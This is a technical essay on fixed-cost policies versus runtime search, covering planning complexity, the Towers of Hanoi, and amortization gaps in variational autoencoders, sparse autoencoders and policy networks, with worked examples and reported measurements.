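# Amortization gaps and the computational limits of fixed-cost policies

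## Fixed-cost policies, search and the question of planning in advance

A policy is a function from the current situation, and perhaps a goal, to the next action. A fixed-cost policy is one that a network of bounded size computes with the same amount of computation for every input, however hard. Much of modern machine learning fits this description, because an ordinary neural network produces its output in one forward pass through a fixed number of layers of arithmetic. How much such a policy can do is an old question in automated planning, the branch of computer science that designs algorithms for finding sequences of actions. The question also comes up in statistics, control engineering and AI safety research.

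Suppose someone asks a trained network how to bring about X, and the network answers in a single forward pass. It may have learned a good action during training and only need to retrieve it. It may find one during the pass by doing something equivalent to comparing options. Or it may do neither and return an action that resembles what succeeded elsewhere. The difference hardly matters for a request to boil an egg, but it matters a good deal for a request to route forty deliveries around roads that closed this morning. Nobody can have solved that exact problem in advance, though somebody may have prepared a method that handles it. It is an open question whether a method that fits into one bounded pass exists for every X, or whether some questions need computation that cannot start until someone asks them.

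A query is one question put to the policy. It describes a situation and may also include a goal or a description of the domain, meaning the rules for what each action does. Runtime deliberation is computation that happens after the query arrives and can increase with the query's difficulty. Search is runtime deliberation that generates candidate actions or plans and compares their consequences.

*Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction within planning. It uses "generalized policy" for a method that chooses a plan's actions one at a time without search, and "search control" for guidance about which paths a search should explore. In Sokoban, for example, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a legal push can leave a box permanently stuck. A policy without search therefore has to pick the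 right box every time, whereas a search can try one box, fail, and go back to try another.

A forward pass could, in principle, compare a few candidate plans across its layers. But the network's size limits how many it can compare, and that limit is fixed before the query arrives, so such a comparison does not count as runtime deliberation.

### Direct and amortized optimization

To amortize a cost is to spread it out. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces the term's use for computation to variational inference, a family of methods for approximating probability distributions, and gives it a general form. Each query $x$ defines an optimization problem

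$$y^\star(x) \in \arg\min_y f(y; x),$$

where $y$ ranges over the possible answers and $f$ measures how bad the answer $y$ is for the query $x$. When the task is to control a robot, $x$ holds the angles and velocities of the joints, $y$ the torques to apply, and $f$ the cost of applying them in that state.

Direct optimization attacks this problem when $x$ arrives. A chess program that grows a tree of moves and replies from the position on the board, and plays the move whose branch looks best, is a direct optimizer; given more time, it grows a larger tree. Amortized optimization instead settles on a function $\hat y_\theta$ beforehand. Training chooses the parameters $\theta$ to make a loss $\mathcal{L}$ small on average over a distribution $p(x)$ of queries,

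$$\theta^\star \in \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\, \mathcal{L}(\hat y_\theta(x), x),$$

and the answer to a new query is then simply $\hat y_{\theta^\star}(x)$. The loss can be the distance to a solution that a slower solver has already found, or the value of $f$ at the proposed answer. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has roughly the same division under other names: model-free methods learn a policy, and model-based methods typically plan with a model of the environment at each step.

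The direct optimization formula minimizes over answers to a single query, while the amortized formula minimizes over parameters shared by all queries. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best answer to its query, while an amortized optimizer finds the best fit to its training queries. How well the amortized optimizer answers queries unlike those depends on how well the function generalizes. Even on familiar queries, the shared function can do worse than optimizing for each query separately. Statisticians call this loss the amortization gap.

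Amortization can greatly reduce computation time. Amos compares the two approaches on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, here of handwritten digits. Solving a batch of 1,024 optimization problems from scratch took 8 seconds, while the amortized model reached solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. This is strong evidence for queries that resemble the training data. Amos notes that such models tend to work best when the solution is predictable from the query, the answer has at most some thousands of dimensions and the range of queries is not too large. The methods also usually assume that the solution changes smoothly with the query. Planning problems may not meet this assumption, since locking one door can change the correct first step from left to right.

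Combinations of amortization and runtime optimization or search are common. Amos calls a model fully amortized if it never uses $f$ after training. A semi-amortized model does use $f$, for instance by starting from a learned guess and taking $K$ small steps downhill on $f$. If the designer fixes $K$ in advance, every query still takes the same amount of computation, so the model remains a fixed-cost policy. If the solver keeps stepping until the answer is good enough, it is deliberating at runtime. The Go program AlphaGo also combines the two, since its tree search uses a trained network to propose moves and evaluate positions.

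### Three readings of "fixed cost"

"Fixed cost" can mean at least three things, and whether a fixed-cost policy can answer every question depends heavily on which meaning applies.

On the strictest reading, a fixed-cost policy is a *constant network*, meaning one network with constant size and running time for problems of every length. Such a network cannot solve every maze, because it can take in only a limited number of symbols. If two mazes have descriptions longer than that limit and differ only in the part the network does not take in, with the exit on the left in one and on the right in the other, the network gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one. This failure comes from input length rather than planning, and the same argument shows that a constant network cannot always tell whether a long list contains the number seven.

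The other extreme is a *constant program*, whose length stays fixed while its running time may grow. Here the answer is trivially yes, because a short program can try every one-step plan, then every two-step plan, and so on, and eventually find a plan for any solvable problem with finitely many states. But this search is runtime deliberation, which a fixed-cost policy was supposed to avoid.

The reading worth testing lies between them and uses a *growing family* of networks, one for each problem size $n$, whose size and running time both stay below some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. All queries of the same size take the same amount of computation. A polynomial limit leaves room to read the whole query and do some work on every part of it, but not to store a table with a row for every possible state. For $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. The growing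 family is a fair idealization of a language model that answers in one pass. A longer text takes more computation, but the number of layers stays the same, and two texts of equal length take the same amount of computation regardless of their difficulty.

Planning researchers encountered this middle reading in the 1990s through universal plans. A universal plan (or reactive plan) is a policy that prescribes an action in every possible state. *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* treats a universal plan as a compact way to store a large set of plans, which is also what people hope a trained policy will be. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström (1996) studied how compact universal plans can be. They defined three kinds of completeness and proved that universal plans with both polynomial size and polynomial running time cannot in general satisfy even the weakest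 kind unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

They add that removing either the size limit or the time limit makes the task trivial. A policy of unlimited size can be a table that lists an action for every state, and a policy with unlimited time can be a short program that runs a complete planner in each state and returns the first step. The task is hard only when the policy must be both small and fast, as a trained network must.

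### A long plan with cheap steps: the Towers of Hanoi

A fixed-cost policy can answer some questions that have long plans, and the Towers of Hanoi is an example. The puzzle has three pegs and $n$ disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one.

*The Tower of Hanoi and Finite Automata* (2009) gives the usual recursive solution, which moves $n+1$ disks by moving the smallest $n$ to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, then the $n$ disks on top of it. If $T(n)$ is the number of moves, then $T(n+1) = 2T(n) + 1$ with $T(1) = 1$, so $T(n) = 2^n - 1$. No shorter solution exists, because the largest disk cannot move until all the others are on the spare peg. Sixty-four disks need about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ moves, or some 585 billion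 years at one move per second.

Yet the *next* move is easy to compute from any legal arrangement, including arrangements that never occur in the standard solution:

1. Take the goal peg as the target, and start with the largest disk.
2. If the disk already stands on the target, keep the target and go on to the next smaller disk.
3. If it does not, write down "move this disk to the target" in place of anything written earlier. Then make the remaining peg, the one that is neither the disk's own peg nor the old target, the new target, since all smaller disks have to wait there. Go on to the next smaller disk.
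4. After the smallest disk, make the move that stands written down. If there is none, the puzzle is solved.

With three disks on peg A and peg C as the goal, the largest disk needs to go to C, so the smaller two must first be on B. The middle disk therefore needs to go to B, so the smallest must first be on C. It is on A, so the first move takes it to C. When the procedure runs again, the smallest disk is already on C, so the procedure last changes its note at the middle disk, which moves to B. The chosen move is always legal because every smaller disk is already on the third peg.

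The procedure looks at each disk once, so a query takes about $n$ steps. For 64 disks that is about 64 steps, while the full solution takes $2^{64} - 1$ moves. The procedure also replaces a table with a row for every arrangement of the disks. *Shortest paths in the Tower of Hanoi graph and finite automata* counts $3^n$ arrangements of $n$ disks, so the table for 64 disks would have about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ rows. The paper notes that finding the shortest route from an arbitrary arrangement to a single tower is simple. When the goal is also an arbitrary arrangement, either of two routes may be the shortest, and the paper describes a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, that determines which one is.

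A policy for arbitrary arrangements cannot do much better than $n$ steps, because the next move may depend on the position of the largest disk. Suppose all the smaller disks are on A and the goal is C. If the largest disk is already on C, the smallest disk moves next, but if the largest is on B, it must move to C first.

For the standard starting position, another policy takes even less computation. Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, write it as nine rules over four yes-or-no features. Three of the features compare the top disks on each pair of pegs, and the fourth records whether it is the smallest disk's turn. On its turn, the smallest disk moves one peg to the left, wrapping around from the first peg to the third. On the other turns, only one legal move leaves the smallest disk in place. These nine rules solve the puzzle for every odd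 number of disks. Bonet and Geffner have to add the turn feature to the usual description of the puzzle, and they need further features to handle even numbers of disks and other pegs, but the number of rules does not grow with $n$.

The whole plan also has a short description. It uses a named routine, or macro, for each $k$ and each of the six ordered pairs of pegs, which moves the top $k$ disks from the first peg to the second. That makes $6n$ macros, each with at most three parts. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2014) proves that an algorithm can find any single action in such a macro plan, say the billionth, in time polynomial in the size of the macro plan, without writing out the actions before it.

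Drexler and colleagues, on the other hand, list the Towers of Hanoi as out of reach for the policies they study. Those policies are guaranteed to finish within a polynomial number of steps, and the puzzle takes $2^n - 1$ moves. The length of the run rules the puzzle out, even though each move still takes little computation.

### P, NP, PSPACE and circuits

If plan length does not make a query hard, something else must, and complexity theory describes the possible causes. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems solvable in time polynomial in the input length. Bonet and Geffner show that finding a plan to clear one named block also takes polynomial time in Blocksworld, a toy domain in which a gripper restacks blocks.

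NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Is there a plan of at most $n^2$ steps?" is such a problem, since the plan is the certificate. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Bäckström and Jonsson take their main example from STRIPS, a standard language that describes states by true-or-false facts and actions by their preconditions and effects. Deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. It is this hard because plans can be exponentially long. For example, $n$ facts can serve as the digits of a binary counter, and a plan that counts from all zeros to all ones takes $2^n - 1$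 actions. If a polynomial limits the length of plans, the problem is in NP. Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP is in PSPACE. Nearly all specialists believe that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

Bäckström and Jonsson also construct planning problems in which the first action can be hard to choose even when the plan is short, whereas the Towers of Hanoi requires a very long plan whose moves are each easy to compute. They start from 3SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of three-part conditions. For each list they build a planning problem that always has a plan. The first action commits to a claim that the list is satisfiable or that it is not, and the rest of the plan has to prove that claim. A proof of satisfiability is short because it only sets the variables and checks each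 condition. A proof of unsatisfiability goes through all $2^n$ assignments and points to a condition that each one violates. Finding a correct first action therefore solves the 3SAT problem, and an algorithm that found one in polynomial time for every solvable planning problem would prove that P equals NP.

The same limit applies to the policies of Drexler and colleagues, by a different argument. If a search-free policy reaches the goal in polynomially many steps whenever a plan exists, and each step takes little computation, then running the policy quickly tests whether a plan exists. Unless P equals NP, no such policy solves every solvable task in an NP-hard class.

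Both arguments concern a single algorithm for problems of all sizes. A growing family of networks gets more help than that, because somebody may spend unlimited effort preparing the network for each size, and Boolean circuits are the standard model for this. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops; its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain from input to output. Every input goes through the same gates. A forward pass with numbers of finite precision amounts to a circuit, and since one circuit takes inputs of one length only, theorists study families with a circuit for each length. (The problems that polynomial-size families solve make up the class P/poly.)

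Planning theorists also store plans in this form. *Complexity Issues in Finding Succinct Solutions of PSPACE-Complete Problems* considers plans in which a polynomial-size circuit computes the next action from the current state. The Hanoi procedure above is easy to write as such a circuit, with a small block of gates for each disk. The blocks form a chain, so both the size and the depth of this circuit grow with $n$, and a network with a fixed number of layers could not copy it step by step.

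If no polynomial-size circuit family solves a planning problem, then no polynomial-size networks can solve it, however they are trained. Even if such a family exists, training may fail to find it.

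## The amortization gap in variational inference and in control

Most measurements of the amortization gap come from variational inference, where the task is to infer the hidden causes of data. This is because researchers can compute both the shared network's answer and a separately optimized answer to the same query, then take the difference. The same definition applies to choosing actions when the choice is posed as an optimization problem.

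### Hidden causes and the evidence lower bound

A latent variable is a quantity that shapes the data without appearing in it. In a drug trial, $x$ might be the concentrations that a laboratory measures in one patient's blood, and the latent variable $z$ the rates at which this patient absorbs and eliminates the drug. A latent variable model has a prior $p(z)$, the probability of each value of $z$ before any measurement, and a likelihood $p(x \mid z)$, the probability of the data if $z$ is the true value. Bayes's rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each $z$ after the measurement:

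$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(z)\,p(x \mid z)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \int p(z)\,p(x \mid z)\,dz.$$

The denominator is the hard part to compute. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) explains that when $z$ has $K$ possible values, a computer can easily add up the $K$ terms. When $z$ is a list of real numbers, the sum becomes an integral, and no practical method computes it exactly in general, especially when a neural network supplies the likelihood.

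Variational inference replaces the integral with an optimization. The statistician chooses a family of simple distributions $q_\lambda(z)$, for example Gaussians, where $\lambda$ holds the mean and the variance, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\lambda \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\lambda}\big[\log q_\lambda(z) - \log p(z \mid x)\big],$$

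which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. This formula still contains the unknown posterior. Substituting $p(z \mid x) = p(x, z)/p(x)$ and rearranging gives

$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\lambda}\big[\log p(x,z) - \log q_\lambda(z)\big]}_{\mathcal{L}(\lambda;\,x)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\lambda \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Statisticians call $p(x)$ the evidence and $\mathcal{L}$ the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, because the KL divergence is never negative and so $\mathcal{L}$ never exceeds $\log p(x)$. Since $\log p(x)$ does not depend on $\lambda$, raising $\mathcal{L}$ lowers the divergence by the same amount. $\mathcal{L}$ contains only quantities that the model supplies, so a computer can estimate it by averaging over values of $z$ drawn from $q_\lambda$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor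 of $e \approx 2.72$ in probability.

Classical variational inference runs this optimization separately for each $x$ to find an optimal $\lambda^*(x)$. Amortized variational inference instead trains an encoder, a network $f_\phi$ that maps $x$ to $\lambda$ in one forward pass, so the encoder is in effect a fixed-cost policy. In a variational autoencoder, training adjusts the encoder together with a decoder, the network that computes $p(x \mid z)$, to raise the average ELBO.

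### Approximation and amortization

An encoder's ELBO can fall short of $\log p(x)$ because the family contains no good answer, or because the encoder fails to output the best answer in the family. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated these causes by subtracting and adding $\mathcal{L}(\lambda^*; x)$:

$$\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}(f_\phi(x); x) = \underbrace{\big[\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}(\lambda^*; x)\big]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\big[\mathcal{L}(\lambda^*; x) - \mathcal{L}(f_\phi(x); x)\big]}_{\text{amortization gap}}.$$

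The left side is the inference gap. The approximation gap equals the KL divergence between the best member of the family and the posterior, and it remains however long one optimizes. The amortization gap is also nonnegative, since $\lambda^*$ maximizes $\mathcal{L}$ for this particular $x$. Running a perfect optimizer on each input would eliminate it.

A small example makes the sizes concrete. Suppose the true posterior for input $x$ is a Gaussian with mean $x^2$ and variance 1, written $N(x^2, 1)$, and that $x$ is $-1$, $0$ or $1$ with equal probability. The encoder may output only $N(a + bx, 1)$ for some fixed numbers $a$ and $b$. Since the family of Gaussians with variance 1 contains the posterior, the approximation gap is zero for every input. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is half the squared distance between their means, so the amortization gap at $x$ is

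$$\tfrac12\,(x^2 - a - bx)^2.$$

The encoder thus has to fit a straight line to the points $(-1, 1)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. By symmetry the best slope is $b = 0$, and the best constant is the average of the three heights, $a = 2/3$. The gap is $1/18$ nat at $x = \pm 1$ and $2/9$ nat at $x = 0$, which averages to $1/9$ nat. At $x = 2$, which was not in the training data, the posterior mean is 4 but the encoder still outputs $2/3$. The gap there is $\tfrac12 (10/3)^2 = 50/9$, or about 5.6 nats, which is fifty times the average on the training inputs.

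The gap depends on both the training inputs and the form of the encoder. If $x = 2$ had been a fourth, equally likely training input, the best line would have been $1 + x$, with a gap of half a nat at each of the four inputs. This line does far better at 2 than the line fitted to the original three inputs, but worse on average at those three. An encoder of the form $a + bx + cx^2$ could match the posterior everywhere. An encoder of the form $a + b|x|$ fits the three original inputs perfectly, with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so testing it only on those inputs would show no gap, but at $x = 2$ it outputs 2 and loses 2 nats.

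### Measurements in variational autoencoders

The true posterior is unknown for real models, so Cremer and colleagues had to estimate each term. They trained variational autoencoders on black-and-white images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and on small color photographs with one bit for each of the three color channels (3-bit CIFAR). After training, they optimized the mean and variance for each image, starting from the prior instead of the encoder's output. The optimizer compared the average ELBO of every 100 steps with the best average so far and stopped after ten comparisons in a row without improvement. Because this was slow, they evaluated 1,000 images of digits, 1,000 of clothing and only 100 photographs. They used the higher of two lower-bound estimates for $\log p(x)$.

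They did this for two families, a plain Gaussian and a more flexible one that passes Gaussian samples through additional learned transformations. The gaps, in nats per training image, were as follows.

| Images | Approximation gap, Gaussian | Amortization gap, Gaussian | Approximation gap, flexible | Amortization gap, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
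| 3-bit CIFAR | 14.75 | 37.47 | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On the digits, the approximation gap and the amortization gap contribute about equally to the inference gap. On the photographs, the amortization gap, which comes from the encoder's failure to find the best Gaussian, accounts for 72 percent. For these models and data, the amortization gap grew as the data became harder to model. Using the flexible family on the photographs removes most of the approximation gap but leaves the amortization gap slightly larger.

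These figures are fairly reliable. The amortization gap is a difference between two ELBOs, so errors in the estimate of $\log p(x)$ do not affect it. If the optimizer stopped before reaching $\lambda^*$, the real gap is larger than the reported one. The approximation gap does depend on $\log p(x)$, but in a check on simulated data, the main estimator was accurate to within 0.1 nat for digits and clothing and within 1 nat for the photographs.

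However, a variational autoencoder's decoder trains alongside its encoder and can learn a model whose posteriors are easy to approximate. In the digit model trained with the Gaussian family, the best Gaussian fell 1.43 nats short of the estimated $\log p(x)$. It fell almost 25 nats short in the model trained with the flexible family, because nothing had pushed that decoder toward Gaussian posteriors. A planner has no such advantage, since the rules of a puzzle don't adapt to the network solving it. Measurements on jointly trained models may therefore understate what a similar network would lose on a fixed problem.

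In one experiment, Cremer and colleagues kept the problem fixed by freezing a decoder trained on digits. They replaced its encoder with newly trained ones that had no hidden layers and so could compute only linear functions of the pixels. With the Gaussian family, the amortization gap was 43.22 nats and the approximation gap was 1.91. With the flexible family, the amortization gap fell to about 13 nats. They attribute the drop to the extra parameters in the transformations, which perform some of the inference that the encoder would otherwise have to do. The amortization gap can therefore vary widely on the same problem, depending on the inference network.

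### Refining the answer for each input

If the encoder's answer is poor but roughly right, a few steps of optimization may repair it. The method in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* (2018) starts from $\lambda_0 = f_\phi(x)$ and then repeats

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \alpha \nabla_\lambda \mathcal{L}(\lambda_k; x)$$

for $K$ steps, where $\alpha$ is the step size and the gradient $\nabla_\lambda \mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which the ELBO rises fastest. In the example above, the gradient with respect to the mean $m$ is simply $x^2 - m$. With $\alpha = 1/2$, each step halves the distance to the right answer and so divides the gap by four. At the unfamiliar input $x = 2$, three steps reduce it from 5.56 nats to 1.39, 0.35 and 0.09. The encoder has no more knowledge of this input than before. The improvement comes from the model, which supplies $p(x, z)$ and so makes it possible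 to tell whether a change in $\lambda$ helps.

*Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* reports that in practice the encoder's output is usually not optimal even when the network is powerful, and that the gap can be significant on complex data sets. Refinement can therefore help even though, by the universal approximation theorem, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, including the function from $x$ to $\lambda^*(x)$. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist for some size of network, not that this size is practical or that training will find the weights.

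Methods of this kind differ mainly in how they train. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version that trains the encoder as if no refinement followed and uses the refined answers only to train the decoder. The semi-amortized method differentiates through all $K$ steps, so the encoder learns to produce good starting points. Iterative amortized inference also learns the update rule, using a network that takes the current $\lambda$ and the gradient of the ELBO and outputs the next $\lambda$. Shu and colleagues reuse the intermediate answers $\lambda_0, \dots, \lambda_{K-1}$, which the other methods discard. They average over samples from the whole sequence when training the decoder and report consistently better models than with the last answer alone.

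With a preset $K$, refinement uses a fixed amount of computation. Cremer and colleagues instead measured the amortization gap against an optimizer that runs until it stops making progress. Their gap therefore compares a fixed-cost policy with runtime deliberation on the same queries, at least for mild problems like this one, where a gradient gives the optimizer a direction at each step.

A gap measured by refinement can come both from sharing one function across inputs and from imperfect training. Rohleff and Schropp (2026) separate the two sources in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, a study of models for drug dosing. They use "amortization gap" only for the loss that remains even with the best encoder the architecture can represent, and call the actual encoder's additional loss the optimization gap. Cremer and colleagues include both in the amortization gap.

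Rohleff and Schropp's data come from 12 patients who took the asthma drug theophylline, with ten blood measurements each. They compared an encoder with free optimization, in which every patient has a separate mean and covariance, and allowed both the same number of optimizer steps per iteration. The encoder settled after about 70 iterations and the free parameters after about 160, since each step on the shared weights improves the answers for all patients at once. But the encoder settled 3.16 nats below the best achievable ELBO, summed over the patients. The free parameters amortize nothing, yet they ended about 2.5 nats below it because their optimizer keeps a fixed step size and so jitters around the optimum. Most of the encoder's shortfall in this small case may therefore have little to do with amortization. The difference of 0.7 nats is only a rough estimate of the loss from sharing,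 because the two runs also ended with slightly different models of the population.

Rohleff and Schropp's main result is a correction that leaves the encoder unchanged. The algorithm draws $K$ candidate values of $z$ from a distribution centered on the encoder's answer and weights each by its probability under the model, divided by its probability under the distribution that proposed it. Averages with these weights approach the correct posterior averages as $K$ grows. Rohleff and Schropp prove that the parameters of the drug model then approach a stationary point of the true likelihood, up to an error proportional to $1/K$, without any assumption about how well the encoder is trained. A bad encoder raises the constant in front of $1/K$, so the algorithm needs more samples. In the theophylline run with ten samples per patient, the encoder's error did little harm because the weights corrected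 for it. The encoder still had a gap of about 2 nats, but the remaining gradient of the log-likelihood fell from 3.5 to 0.25.

### When a larger encoder closes the gap

A simpler remedy is to enlarge the encoder. When Cremer and colleagues widened its hidden layers from 200 to 500 units, the Gaussian family's amortization gap on training images shrank from 1.34 to 1.11 nats for digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 for clothing. But the larger encoder overfitted. On held-out images, its ELBO was clearly lower than that of a model with a smaller encoder and a flexible family, although the two decoders were about equally good.

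Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, conclude that it can be better to limit the encoder. One of their methods adds random noise to the encoder's input during training. Under simplifying assumptions, the best encoder then outputs a weighted average of the answers that suit nearby training inputs, so similar inputs receive similar answers. On test images of digits, adding noise reduced the inference gap from 8.54 to 6.34 nats and slightly improved the model's likelihood. On Caltech 101 Silhouettes, a set of object outlines, the gap fell from 28.90 to 23.40. On OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the gap rose from 12.03 to 12.56, but the likelihood still improved.

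Shu and colleagues show that the gap on training inputs and the gap on new inputs can move in opposite directions. They chose data sets with few training examples, where overfitting is a danger, so their results do not establish that small encoders are better in general. The remedy also depends on similar inputs having similar answers, which planning problems do not guarantee.

*Amortized Variational Inference* (Margossian and Blei, 2023) gives two conditions under which an encoder could close the gap, overfitting aside. First, identical data points must have identical optimal answers, since a function cannot return different outputs for the same input. Second, the class of encoders must contain the function from data points to optimal answers.

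They prove that the first condition holds for what they call simple hierarchical models, in which each data point $x_n$ has its own latent variable $z_n$ and depends on the other points only through parameters that all points share. The drug trial has this form. In their simplest example, $x_n$ is a shared constant plus $\tau z_n$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the optimal mean for $z_n$ is

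$$\frac{\tau}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\,(x_n - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the data. This is a straight line in $x_n$, and the optimal variance is the same for all points. An encoder with three parameters therefore has no amortization gap on this problem, whether the data set has ten points or ten million. In experiments with several models, including a Bayesian neural network, Margossian and Blei likewise found that the encoder did not have to grow with the number of data points. The intercept of the line does depend on $\bar{x}$, however, so the ideal function belongs to one data set. Their result concerns agreement with separate optimization on that data and makes no promise about a new data set with a different average.

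The first condition fails for a hidden Markov model, in which each hidden state depends on the one before it. Two time steps can have the same observation but need different answers because their neighbors differ. For some other time series, Margossian and Blei close the gap by giving the encoder the previous observation as a second input. They show that this kind of extension does not close it for the hidden Markov model. A larger network does not help either, because the encoder's inputs do not determine the right answer.

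Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, study missing inputs and define a separate "conditioning gap". Many models of sequences give the encoder only past observations, although the true posterior also depends on future ones. The encoder must then give the same approximate posterior for all sequences that share a past. If the missing information would place the true posterior at one of two distant values, the approximation that maximizes the average ELBO is a narrow peak between them, with almost no probability at either. On traffic data, handwritten digits and recordings of drone flights, encoders that received all the relevant observations gave better models. Bayer and colleagues expect little loss when the observations already determine the hidden state or when its dynamics are deterministic. For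 decisions, the analogous case is a policy that receives no report of which roads closed this morning. Neither a larger network nor longer deliberation on the same input would supply that information.

Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, always have an amortization gap, even though their encoders receive sufficient inputs. Researchers use them to interpret neural networks by describing a network's internal state, a list of $M$ numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of more than $M$. Finding the best few directions for a given state is an optimization problem called sparse coding. A sparse autoencoder amortizes this problem with one matrix multiplication, followed by the same simple nonlinear function on each output. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that such an encoder must have a nonzero amortization gap, even where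 compressed sensing theory guarantees that the sparse solution is recoverable.

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Take five directions $d_1, \dots, d_5$ in a plane, 72 degrees apart, and let every input be a positive multiple $c$ of exactly one of them. A perfect encoder outputs $c$ for that direction and zero for the other four. Suppose the encoder's nonlinear function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. To output $c$ whenever the input is $c\,d_1$, the encoder needs a weight vector $w$ with $w \cdot d_1 = 1$ and no added constant. To output zero for inputs along the two neighboring directions, it needs $w \cdot d_2 \le 0$ and $w \cdot d_5 \le 0$. But $d_2 + d_5$ is about $0.62\,d_1$, so $w \cdot d_2$ and $w \cdot d_5$ add up to about 0.62, and at least one of them is positive. The encoder's output for $d_1$ is therefore positive on inputs along at least one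 neighboring direction, where it should be zero. An encoder that takes the dot product of the input with each of the five directions and keeps only the largest result is exactly right on all these inputs.

The theorem rules out a particular shallow architecture, and adding one operation can be enough to avoid its limit. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the gap as zero only if the encoder family is expressive enough, and training good enough, to produce an optimal code for each input. A hardness theorem would have to exclude every network below a certain rate of growth, regardless of depth or training. A measured amortization gap does not do that, because it is the loss of one trained encoder on one distribution of inputs, and a larger or better-trained encoder may reduce it to zero.

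### The gap for policies

Choosing an action fits the same scheme if one treats it as an optimization for each state. This optimization is easy in some systems. Amos mentions control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which engineers often solve with the linear quadratic regulator. The best action in these problems is a linear function of the state, so a linear policy has no amortization gap. More complicated systems usually have no such formula, and controllers often have to respond quickly, so reinforcement learning almost always trains a policy network instead.

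Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, work out the parallel with variational inference. Let $Q(s, a)$ be the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The policy outputs parameters $\lambda$ of a distribution $\pi_\lambda$ over actions, again typically a mean and a variance. In each state the objective is

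$$J(\lambda; s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\lambda}\big[Q(s, a)\big] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\lambda \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $p_0$ is a reference distribution, for example a uniform one, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the second term holds the policy near it. This $J$ takes the place of the ELBO. An ordinary policy network $f_\phi$ takes the place of the encoder, and its amortization gap in state $s$ is

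$$\max_\lambda J(\lambda; s) - J(f_\phi(s); s).$$

The numerical example applies directly to control. Suppose that in state $s$ the best torque is $s^2$, that applying torque $a$ reduces the reward by $\tfrac12(a - s^2)^2$, and that $\alpha$ is zero. A policy that must be linear in $s$ and trains on the states $-1$, $0$ and $1$ learns to apply a torque of $2/3$ everywhere. It loses an average of $1/9$ on the training states and $50/9$ in state 2.

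Marino and colleagues reduce the gap by adapting iterative amortized inference to actions. Their network takes the state, the current $\lambda$ and the gradient of $J$, and outputs an improved $\lambda$. It typically does this a fixed number of times before the agent acts, so the result is still a fixed-cost policy. On tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, such as making a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant" move, it performed better than ordinary policy networks. In one hopper state, a map of $J$ shows the ordinary network's output some distance from the optimum and the iterative network's output close to it. In one ant state with two separate regions of good actions, the iterative network found both when it started from different points, whereas an ordinary network with a single Gaussian output can find only one.

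Marino and colleagues write, however, that the gap had only a minor direct effect on a policy's performance in evaluation in these tasks. It does more harm during training, because an agent that rarely tries the best actions collects less useful data. The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that fixed-cost policies are inadequate for control.

A change of objective matters more, because an ordinary policy network uses $J$ only in training and keeps choosing the same actions if the rewards change afterwards. The iterative network receives the gradient of the current $J$, and Marino and colleagues found that it could improve actions under a different value estimate from the one used in training. This helps with new goals, provided that somebody supplies the new $Q$. A policy that takes a description of the goal as input could also respond to a change, but only as well as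 it generalizes from its training goals.

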